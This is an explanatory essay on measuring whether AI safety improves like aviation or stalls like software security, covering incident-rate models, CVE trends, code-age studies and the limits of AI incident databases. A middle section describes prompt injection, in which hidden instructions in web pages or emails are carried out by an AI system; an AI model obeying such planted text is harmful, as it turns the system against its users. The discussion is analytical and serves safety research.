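# How to measure whether AI safety is following aviation's learning curve or software's record

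## The two forecasts and the records behind them

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through their own errors, misuse or attacks by outsiders. Because modern AI is young, people often predict how this work will turn out by looking at older technologies. Comparisons with aviation and software lead to opposite forecasts.

Forecasters who take commercial aviation as the precedent expect AI to follow a learning-curve trajectory, in which harm per unit of use falls as experience accumulates. Flying was many times more dangerous half a century ago than it is now, and it became safer while airlines, engineers and regulators investigated crashes and removed their causes. Other forecasters start from software security, where programmers have fixed flaws for decades and researchers and criminals keep finding more. They expect a software-like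 trajectory, in which developers fix individual flaws but new or similar ones keep appearing, with no lasting decline in harm per unit of use.

### Incidents, exposure and severity

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, conversations with a chatbot, or tasks for an AI agent (a system that does multi-step work on its own). The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Severity is the amount of harm in an incident.

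Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. In the first year the agent processes 200,000 requests and pays the wrong person four times, at a cost of $30 each. In ten other cases a clerk notices the mistake and stops the payment. That makes four incidents, ten near misses and an incident rate of 2 per 100,000 requests. In the second year the shop gives the agent a million requests, and ten payments go astray. Incidents have more than doubled, yet the incident rate has halved to 1 per 100,000, and a manager who looked only at the count would wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse. Now suppose that nine of those ten errors cost $30 and the tenth cost $50,000. The shop has lost far more per request than in the first year, in spite of the better rate. (All this assumes that the shop hears of every wrong payment, which nobody can assume of real incident records.)

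### Aviation and the learning curve

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management at MIT, has tracked the danger of flying over several decades with one simple measure, passenger deaths per boarding. It answers the question of how likely someone with a boarding pass is to die on the journey. His latest worldwide figures, from a paper with Jan Reig Torra, appear in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*:

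| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 from the first period to the last, or roughly 7% a year, which halves it every decade. The figures include deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks but exclude deaths from Covid-19 caught on board, which Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately.

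This trend is almost impossible to see in single years. Twelve people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, an account of Barnett's previous update. Because the numbers vary so much, he prefers to look a decade at a time. This makes the same curve hard to find in AI, especially for rare and severe events, because general-purpose chatbots have been in mass use for only about four years.

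Barnett suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that the decline came from a mixture of technology (such as collision-avoidance systems), extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board. Differences between countries give some support to the idea that institutions matter. In 2018–2022 the death risk was about 1 in 80 million boardings in each of the two safer groups of countries. In the third group, which includes most of the world's poorer states, deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as frequent as in the safest group. The risk there had roughly halved too, but Barnett notes that these countries could in theory have caught up faster by applying lessons from elsewhere. The world's accumulated experience of flying was the same for all three groups, so experience alone can't explain their safety records.

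R. B. Duffey, of Atomic Energy of Canada, and J. W. Saull, of the International Federation of Airworthiness, have argued for years that aviation is not a special case. In *Errors in technological systems* (2003), they examined records of shipping losses, industrial injuries, car deaths, train derailments, medical errors, nuclear events and mining accidents, some covering about 200 years. They concluded that all the data follow learning curves that descend towards a minimum rate.

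The underlying assumption is what Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, call the learning hypothesis, that people learn from their mistakes as they gain experience. The error rate therefore drops steeply at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off above zero. Duffey and Saull plot errors against accumulated experience instead of calendar years. For British ships between 1994 and 2004, they measured experience in years afloat. Accidents per merchant vessel fell along the curve. Duffey and Saull were surprised to find that fishing boats were already at the bottom of it, with about one accident a year for every twenty boats. For oil spills in the United States, they measured experience by the amount of oil shipped and found a curve of the same shape.

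A learning curve can level off while the accident rate is still uncomfortably high. Duffey and Saull put the minimum loss rate for large ships worldwide between 1972 and 1998 at about one in a thousand each year, close to the typical rate they estimated for American wrecks since 1800. In Barnett's data, the risk to airline passengers does not seem to have reached a minimum yet.

A harder problem is that the hypothesis can be made to fit nearly any trend. If the rate falls, people are learning. If it stays flat, they have either reached the minimum or failed to maintain an environment in which people learn. If it rises, they are forgetting. Duffey and Saull have good evidence that error rates in many industries fell as experience grew. That is a reason to take the learning-curve forecast seriously for AI, but it doesn't let us predict which industries will keep learning.

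### Software and the growing list of flaws

When someone publicly discloses a software security flaw, it normally receives a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The catalogue grew faster in 2026 than in any earlier year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by the afternoon of 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with seven weeks of the year left. Microsoft alone issued 206 security fixes in June, a record at the time, and 1,474 in October, according to *100,000 Bugs And Counting* (Madgula, 2026).

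VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge and says researchers found the majority of the flaws with its help, as reported in Loupia (2026), *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. This is an expert judgement, not a tally. By early November, VulnCheck could trace only 442 flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, but many other researchers and firms also search code with AI tools.

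Decades of repairs have not ended the problem, partly because attackers learn from the repairs too. Criminals can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, whereas physical hazards in aviation, such as gravity, do not adapt to safety measures. In 2018–19, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly revealed flaw, according to figures from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant that Madgula cites; by 2024, attacks were starting about a day before a fix existed. VulnCheck measures the interval differently, from publication to known exploitation, and gets a much longer one, but its median also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

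The number of recorded flaws is still not a harm rate, because attackers don't exploit most of them. About 1.4% of the 2026 entries, or 1,363, are on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Some entries may not be vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, points out that the Linux kernel team, the third-largest publisher of entries in 2025, assigns numbers knowing that some will turn out to be ordinary bugs.

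The count also depends on how hard people look and how much they write down. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) examined January to April, when new entries ran 46% above an official forecast. Most of the excess came from two organisations that had expanded their cataloguing. One of them, GitHub, recorded 4,313 entries, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely because its staff were giving CVE numbers to flaws already on its own lists. Less than 1% of the added entries needed urgent action by Gamblin's test. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* observes that a dip in the count, similarly, often means that analysts were ill or on holiday. Cataloguing probably does not fully explain the later months, though. Gamblin's revised projection for all of 2026 was 65,632 entries, and by mid-November the actual total was already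 about 50% higher.

Even a count of real, newly found flaws would be ambiguous, because it can rise both when programmers create flaws faster and when they clear a backlog. An Anthropic model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla then patched in a single version of its Firefox browser. Those bugs raised the count of discovered flaws, but fixing them made Firefox safer, which is what people who believe in learning curves would hope to see.

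Flaws that attackers have used are a closer measure of harm than published flaws, and their number is growing much more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 10% more exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to new CVE entries has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after a flaw does, so the recent figures will probably rise. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, never divides one count by the other, because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the count of published flaws.

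The absolute number of exploited vulnerabilities is still rising. Google's researchers counted 141 among those disclosed between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. But none of these counts has a denominator like Barnett's boardings to adjust for how much software the world was running, and one exploited flaw may hurt a single firm or ten thousand. The CVE record is therefore strong evidence that flaws do not run out but weak evidence about harm per unit of use, and some kinds of software have become safer.

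### Who expects which course for AI

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) for treating AI like earlier engineered systems, as the latest in a line that includes aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity. Her main reason is that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures, and she thinks the same logic could guide standards for AI, although she grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges. She also wants AI to have a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. Because her list includes cybersecurity as well as aviation, AI's place on it does not settle whether AI safety will follow aviation's record or software's.

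The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related view. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that the real bottleneck is the time people need to learn new skills and change how they work, and that AI safety does not call for extraordinary steps such as a pause. If that is right, society has time to learn from failures while they are still small. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects may well arrive gradually even if AI is not continuous with past technologies, and that controlling it may take technical breakthroughs that a mere tool would not need.

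The most concrete reason for doubt is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system carries them out. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the user's text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with no built-in division between data and instructions, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

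Others doubt the aviation precedent on more general grounds. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Viewpoint*, apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that major accidents are nearly unavoidable, given enough time, in complex systems with tightly coupled parts. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and becoming more so. Airlines also have a strong commercial reason to learn from crashes, because crashes kill their own customers, while the victims of an AI failure may be people who never chose to use the system.

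The NCSC's argument about prompt injection is persuasive, but it covers only one class of flaw, and a permanent flaw need not cause harm at a constant rate. Developers might add enough other protections that successful attacks become rare or easy to undo. Kasirzadeh's argument relies on a long history of learning in other fields, which shows that AI developers could learn to make their systems safer but not that they will.

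### Why the choice matters

Under the learning-curve forecast, it makes sense to spend on investigation, near-miss reporting and standards that tighten as evidence comes in. Wider use is then tolerable and even helpful, because it produces the experience that improves safety. Under the software-like forecast, each additional task carries about as much risk as the last, so wider use multiplies the harm and the money is better spent on containing damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC already gives similar advice for prompt injection, recommending that defenders concentrate on reducing the impact of attacks.

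Containment can make AI agents less useful. According to The Record, one possible remedy that the NCSC's technical director mentioned would, as its author admitted, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A government or company that wrongly expects the software-like course gives up useful systems because of flaws that developers would have fixed anyway. If it wrongly expects the aviation-like course, it gives agents access to bank accounts and medical records in anticipation of an improvement that never comes.

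Growth in use complicates both positions. If AI matched aviation's pace and halved its incident rate in a decade while use grew tenfold, the number of incidents a year would still rise fivefold.

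## Stating the forecasts so that they can fail

A forecast that fits every possible record can't be tested. Supporters of the learning curve have explained a flat record in two ways. Duffey and Saull placed the loss rate of large ships at the bottom of a learning curve. Duffey (2009) lists almost the same constant rate among systems that "do not show significant learning", along with medical errors. People who expect AI safety to follow software's course can also claim support from any record, because someone will always find another flaw.

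The remedy is to write the predictions down before reading the data. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, describes a case where this wasn't done. The US military adopted a policy of "defending forward", which uses cyber operations against hostile states to make hacking America more costly for them. Its champions promised a strong effect but never said whether attacks would drop steeply and then level off or only grow more slowly, so Healey finds it hard to tell whether the policy has worked.

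### Two models of the incident rate

Both forecasts are about how the incident rate, λ (lambda), changes with cumulative exposure, E, which is the total use since counting began.

Under Duffey's learning hypothesis, the rate falls in proportion to how far it still has to fall. That gives an exponential decline to a floor:

λ(E) = λmin + (λ0 − λmin)e^(−kE)

Here λ0 is the starting rate, λmin is the floor and k is the speed of learning. An AI agent might start with 10 incidents per million tasks and have a floor of 2. If the first 50 million tasks bring the rate down to 6, they halve the gap between the rate and the floor. Each further 50 million tasks halves the gap again, so the rate falls to 4 and then to 3.

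Duffey finds that a k of about 3 fits records as different as coal-mining injuries, oil spills and heart surgery on infants, once he rescales experience so that each record runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, an industry closes 95% of the gap by the end of its record. The rescaling helps compare industries but doesn't help forecast AI, because nobody knows where AI's record will end. Duffey also picks a measure of experience to suit each case, such as flights for airline crashes or burn time for rockets. These choices are sensible, but a forecaster who can still change the unit after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that makes the data fit the curve.

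Engineers who test new machines often use a power law instead, which gives the total number of incidents so far, N:

N(E) = aE^b

The constant a sets the scale, and the exponent b shows whether the system is getting safer. According to *NHPP power law*, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's handbook, the system is improving when b is between 0 and 1, because incidents then grow more slowly than use. If b equals 1, incidents grow in proportion to use and the system is not improving. If b is above 1, the system is getting worse.

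Suppose a chatbot's developer records 100 incidents in the first billion conversations, and the total is 350 after 5 billion. Dividing the logarithm of 3.5 by the logarithm of 5 gives a b of about 0.78, so the developer is learning. The rate fell from 100 incidents per billion conversations in the first billion to 62.5 per billion over the next four billion. At this exponent, every doubling of cumulative exposure lowers the rate by about 14%.

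That would be slow by industrial standards. The typical values in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* correspond to a b between 0.4 and 0.7. But they come from tests in which engineers look for faults to remove. The power law assumes that this work continues. Once the repairs stop, the rate stays where it is, however much the system is used.

In the long run, the power law with b below 1 takes the incident rate ever closer to zero, whereas the exponential model stops it at the floor. Telling the two models apart takes a lot of data. Suppose total use of the chatbot doubles again, from 5 billion to 10 billion conversations. About 250 more incidents follow if the power law continues to hold, and about 272 if learning stops at once and the rate stays at its current level. Chance alone typically moves such counts by about 16 in either direction, so one more doubling would not show whether the developer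 was still learning.

This problem turns up in real test data. The NASA engineer Harry Jones, in *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, reanalysed a standard record of 56 failures. The usual fit gives a b of 0.927, from which a US military handbook concludes that reliability was still growing. Jones points out that the failure rate had stopped falling after about 100 of the roughly 400 hours. Across 14 such records, the final rate averaged 14% of the initial one, and it came close to zero only once. (The percentage is rough. In the 56-failure record, for instance, the initial rate depends on a single early failure.)

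Anyone who predicts a learning curve for AI also has to state the level at which the incident rate will stop falling. A learning curve that has reached its minimum and a software-like course both produce a flat line, and they differ in how far the rate fell first. Airline deaths per boarding fell 39-fold in about half a century, so aviation would still be a success if the rate levelled off now. If AI's incident rate fell by a tenth and then stopped falling, few people would say that AI had followed aviation.

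Supporters of the software-like forecast should also say how long a decline must last before they would abandon it. Jones notes that a major redesign can raise the reliability a machine eventually reaches while adding new kinds of failure, which engineers then have to remove in another round of testing. The rate may therefore fall during the life of one product and jump when the next one arrives. A fair test has to cover several releases, because this pattern could look like learning over a year and like decay over a single month.

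Other curves are possible. In *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, a study of US Air Force jet fighters, Kamins (1968) found that a hyperbolic model represented the trends more accurately than a learning curve did. Forecasters can defend any of these formulas if they choose one before they look at the data.

### Old code and new code

Software's security record is more complicated than the usual picture of endless patching without improvement. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether software gets more secure with age, using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. Earlier work by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline in reported flaws for three of four operating systems. If even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

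Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws reported over the 7.5 years from May 1998 to November 2005. They then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find out when each flaw had entered. This let them separate flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions, which an ordinary count of reports combines.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow drop. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and a fitted model put the share still undiscovered at the end at about a third. Because at least 61% of the final version's code had not changed since 1998, the old flaws greatly affected its overall security.

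In code that the developers added later, the rate of reported flaws showed no clear trend, ranging from 0 to 33 per million new or altered lines depending on the version. The rate peaked in version 2.4, which introduced new encryption software. Ozment and Schechter suspect that security features attract more bug hunters, so the peak may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They analysed 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, tracing the lines each patch changed back to the release that introduced them. In both programs, the number of flaws per million lines mostly fell from one release to the next, both overall and in inherited code, but fluctuated in new code. They conclude that both programs became more secure even though today's developers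 do not necessarily write safer code.

Repairs make old code safer, but each batch of new code adds flaws. A program improves overall if programmers remove flaws faster than they add them, which is more likely when most of the code stays the same.

Neither study could correct for how hard people were searching for flaws. Shi and colleagues warn that the latest releases may look cleaner than they are because some of their flaws have yet to turn up. Many such flaws did turn up in Firefox, where monthly security fixes ranged from 17 to 31 throughout 2025 and then reached 423 in April 2026, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The main reason for the jump was a search with AI models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 15- and 20-year-old bugs among the finds.

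Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the same model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD too, so the flaw had been in the code during nearly all of both studies. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an AI system found twelve flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that human experts had audited for over two decades. Three of the flaws dated from 1998–2000. These findings suggest that reports of flaws can dwindle because searchers have reached the limit of their tools, well before the flaws run out. They don't refute the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured, since their own model left plenty of flaws undiscovered.

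Reports can also rise because a project is getting safer. In 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys and passwords from web servers. The project was nearly dormant at the time, with no full-time developers and about $2,000 a year in donations. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) counts 66 reported flaws in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Newly funded developers simplified the code and adopted better practices during those five years, so a forecast that better security would mean fewer reports would have been wrong.

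Mozilla's account also contains the kind of success that learning-curve supporters should predict. Security researchers had found several ways for an attacker to escape from the sandbox, the walled-off part of Firefox that handles web pages, by tampering with shared templates for objects in the program. Mozilla changed the design so that the templates are frozen by default, rather than fixing each flaw separately. When AI models searched for flaws in 2026, they tried the same route many times, according to the logs, and the new design stopped them.

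### What a new AI model resembles

A new AI model could behave like inherited code, which gets safer, or like new code, which has no reliable trend. In one respect it looks like new code, because developers adjust a model's internal numbers throughout training, so no part of it corresponds to the 61% of OpenBSD that nobody had touched. Developers also can't copy a repair line by line from one model to the next, and new abilities create new ways to fail.

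On the other hand, much of what surrounds a model carries over to the next one. Developers keep their training data, staff and tests for past failures, along with the filters and permission systems around the model, which are ordinary software that they can patch. Kamins found that when a company brought a lot of technical experience from one aircraft to the next, the safety of its fighters may have benefited as much as from a second engine. The fighters also became more reliable with years of service, as long as the Air Force kept up its maintenance and improvement programmes.

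A new model is probably closer to a new aircraft from an experienced manufacturer than to either kind of code, but how much experience carries over has to be measured. One way is to compare successive models at the same stage of use, such as the first 100 million tasks. If experience carries over, each model should start with a lower incident rate than the one before. If every release is like new code, the starting rates will show no lasting trend, however well developers repair each model afterwards.

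### When defences improve and losses don't

Healey and Jain (2025) have already tried this approach in cybersecurity. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, they ask what defenders should expect to see if the advantage were shifting their way, then compare those expectations with data from security firms. They divide the question into threat, vulnerability and consequence. If the threat is shrinking, attackers should have to give up easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, and defenders should catch them sooner. If software is becoming less vulnerable, severe flaws should become rarer and companies should patch faster. If the consequences are shrinking, there should be fewer incidents and smaller losses.

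The threat and vulnerability measures mostly improved. In 2011, by Mandiant's figures, intruders stayed inside a company's network for more than 400 days before anyone caught them. Now they stay about a dozen days. The share of applications without any of the ten best-known kinds of web security flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. The median time companies took to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024.

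Losses, however, have grown. Healey and Jain cite the research firm Cyentia, which found that companies now report 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and that a typical firm is 3.7 times as likely to have one. The median loss per incident is 15.2 times as high, and nearly eight times as high relative to the firm's revenue. Greater disclosure may account for part of the rise in incidents, but it would not by itself explain why the typical loss grew so much. But ransomware gangs took in 35% less money in 2024, and insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents are falling.

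The average also combines two opposite trends. Firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are a third less likely to suffer an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely. Barnett's groups of countries differed in a similar way. The same could happen with AI if only large companies can afford careful deployment.

Healey and Jain attribute the persistent losses to pressure that drives out the weakest attackers and leaves "fewer but fiercer predators". Greater exposure may also explain them, since companies now keep far more of their business online. Whatever the cause, victims of cyberattacks lost more even though attackers had to work harder, so a learning-curve supporter can't treat AI systems becoming harder to attack as proof that harm is falling.

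The method has weaknesses. Much of the data already existed when Healey and Jain wrote their propositions, so this was an easier test than predicting the future. They also count it as good news that attackers now exploit new flaws much sooner, on the theory that quick patching forces attackers to hurry, but the speed-up could equally mean that attackers are getting better. A measure can't test a claim if both sides can interpret the same result in their favor, so they have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

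A 2026 follow-up from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, uses the same framework and finds that software has continued to improve. The estimated likelihood that attackers will exploit an average flaw fell by nearly a third in less than five years. But the share of applications with known flaws left unrepaired for more than a year rose from 42% to 49%. Companies are fixing flaws faster but still falling behind, largely because their engineers work on new features instead. AI has not solved this so far. In tests of 100 language models, coding tasks produced a vulnerability 45% of the time on average, although the rate was 30% for the reasoning models of late 2025.

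Aspen Digital also argues that growth in the amount of software has not cancelled these gains, because the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has been flat or falling. The rise in Google's count for 2026 weakens that argument.

### Predictions for the four measurements

Some observations are consistent with both forecasts, so they can't be used to choose between them. The most important is a rising number of incidents. In the chatbot example, where b is 0.78, if cumulative use doubled annually, incidents per year would grow by about 72% a year, compared with 100% if there were no learning at all. Every year would set a new record in both cases. Counts of discovered flaws are no better as a test, because they depend so much on how people search for them.

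The table applies the two forecasts to four measurements. The incident rate is the one modelled above. Recurrence means that a type of failure happens again after the developer said it was fixed. Attack cost is the time, money and skill that someone needs to make a system do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Tail severity is the size of the rarest and worst incidents, and how quickly the probability of an incident falls as its size increases.

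The thresholds of three model generations and three doublings of exposure are judgement calls. Others could reasonably choose stricter ones, as long as they do so before looking at the data. All the predictions assume that the share of incidents that get recorded stays about the same. The rows can give conflicting results, as the measures in cybersecurity did.

| Measurement | Learning-curve forecast | Evidence against it | Software-like forecast | Evidence against it | Both forecasts |
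|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | b stays clearly below 1, and each new model starts out safer than the last, until the rate nears a floor named in advance | b of 1 or more over three doublings of exposure, with the rate still far above the named floor | b stays near 1 in the long run; gains made on one model disappear with the next | The rate keeps falling across three model generations | More incidents each year while use grows quickly |
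| Recurrence | Failure types rarely return after a fix, even in new models | Variants return about as often as before the fix | Developers stop the exact failure they saw, but close variants keep appearing | Whole failure types stay away for three generations | Some failures of kinds nobody has seen before |
| Attack cost | The cost rises with each generation, even for attackers with the newest tools | The cost is no higher after three generations | The cost rises after a repair, then drops when attackers find another way in | A rise that lasts for three generations | Published attacks stop working on updated systems; skilled attackers sometimes find new ones |
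| Tail severity | The chance of an incident above a fixed size falls per unit of use | That chance holds steady or rises as exposure grows | That chance shows no lasting fall, and may rise as AI agents gain wider access | A sustained fall, over enough use to rule out luck | The worst incident on record gets worse from time to time |

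## What incident databases and company disclosures leave out

All the predictions in the last section assume that the record includes about the same share of incidents each year. That share, the reporting fraction, is the number of recorded incidents divided by the number that happened. Nobody knows the reporting fraction for AI, and there are good reasons to think it is changing.

Reported incidents can increase even as an AI system becomes safer. In a made-up example, people use a system 10 million times in one year and 40 million times in the next, while harm falls from 100 incidents per million uses to 50. If the share of incidents that get reported rises from 1% to 3%, perhaps because journalists have become more interested, the number of reports rises from 10 to 60.

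| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million |
| True incidents per million uses | 100 | 50 |
| True incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting fraction | 1% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 60 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 1 | 1.5 |

The true rate has halved, but the recorded rate has risen by half. Dividing incidents by use doesn't correct this, because the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting fraction. In the power law from the last section, b is about 0.68 for true incidents but about 1.21 for recorded ones, so a system that is improving quite fast seems to be getting worse. Conversely, if the reporting fraction fell from 3% to 1%, a developer whose system was no safer than before would seem to have cut its incident rate by two-thirds.

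### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, but the AIID's founders had no such reports for AI, so they collected events that had attracted enough attention for journalists or researchers to write about them. According to the AIID, users should therefore treat its contents as "public incidents" and not as all known incidents.

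Volunteers supply the reports in incident databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people pass on articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically for incidents. If some of the busiest contributors stopped, the number of recorded incidents could drop even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same.

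Editors then decide whether a submission describes an incident, using the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). There has to be a specific event, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and an AI system without which that harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way. Alleged harm is enough, and near misses count if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors include a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually leave out one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They also tend to exclude failed benchmarks, demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used in practice, and studies that report a pattern without identifiable events.

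The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software instead of volunteers for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models keep very few of the roughly 1,000 AI events a day, although the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average.

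When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases in 2026, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Part of the gap comes from double counting. The OECD's software adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become separate events, and lawsuits and follow-up stories often arrive months afterward. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots linked to self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

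The OECD also replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and began to reclassify the earlier entries. Until it finishes, any comparison across that date partly compares two classification methods. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the entries more cautiously, to track which topics gain or lose share of media coverage.

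The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AIID and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity, so it has the same gaps. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports a total of 1,600 incidents and warns that nobody has yet finished systematically validating the labels.

A pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. When the models assigned risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of them agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. With clearer instructions, the best model agreed with the reviewers as much as they agreed with each other. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for other incidents.

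Between 2021 and 2025, a shrinking share of the incidents in the tracker came from AI systems that lacked capability or robustness, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This doesn't establish that AI safety is following the learning curve, because such failures could have become more common and still made up a smaller share of the total. Recorded incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices have risen dramatically since 2022 and now account for about half of all recorded incidents.

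### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Almost every feature of this harm makes it likely to be filtered out before it reaches a database.

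Someone first has to detect the harm. A woman who is refused a loan sees only her own case, while the pattern is visible only across thousands of decisions. Slow and widely spread harms often go undetected. Then someone has to attribute the harm to AI. The woman may blame her income, or never learn that software made the decision. A man who sends money to a caller with a cloned voice may report it as ordinary fraud.

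An incident can be disclosed only if somebody makes a record of it that survives. If a bank keeps no log of the individual scores its software gives applicants and later replaces the software, investigators will have nothing to examine. Many harms in unregulated industries are left out for this reason. The record must also reach someone willing and able to publish it. Banks have little reason to volunteer it, and the rejected applicants may all lack the money to sue. Governments sometimes keep terrorism cases quiet for reasons of national security.

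Even if a local newspaper covers the story, a contributor or a news service still has to capture it, and both are more likely to find English-language reports about well-known companies. Harms to people in poorer countries drop out at this stage. The last filter is scope. The AIID's editors would normally file a harm as an "issue" if the only evidence is a statistical study of postcodes, because the study contains no specific event. That rule excludes a lot of systemic harm. By contrast, a fatal driverless car crash easily gets through all six filters, as does an American chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral.

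The losses multiply, so if half of the remaining incidents get through each filter, only one in 64 (1.6%) reaches the database. If 60% get through each filter, 4.7% reach it. A modest improvement at every filter can therefore triple the reporting fraction, as in the example at the start of this section.

### Checking the AIID against compulsory reports

For driverless cars in California, researchers can compare the AIID with a much fuller record. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the DMV's data to test whether researchers can tell from the AIID alone how a risk is developing.

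Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. A type of incident can be absent from the record, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare because controls are working. They applied the same rules to the AIID and DMV data separately, so each month has two labels.

The labels matched in 15.3% of the 85 months. Some matches would occur by luck, however, and given how often each label appeared, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7% of months. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the largest amount above chance that was possible:

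κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

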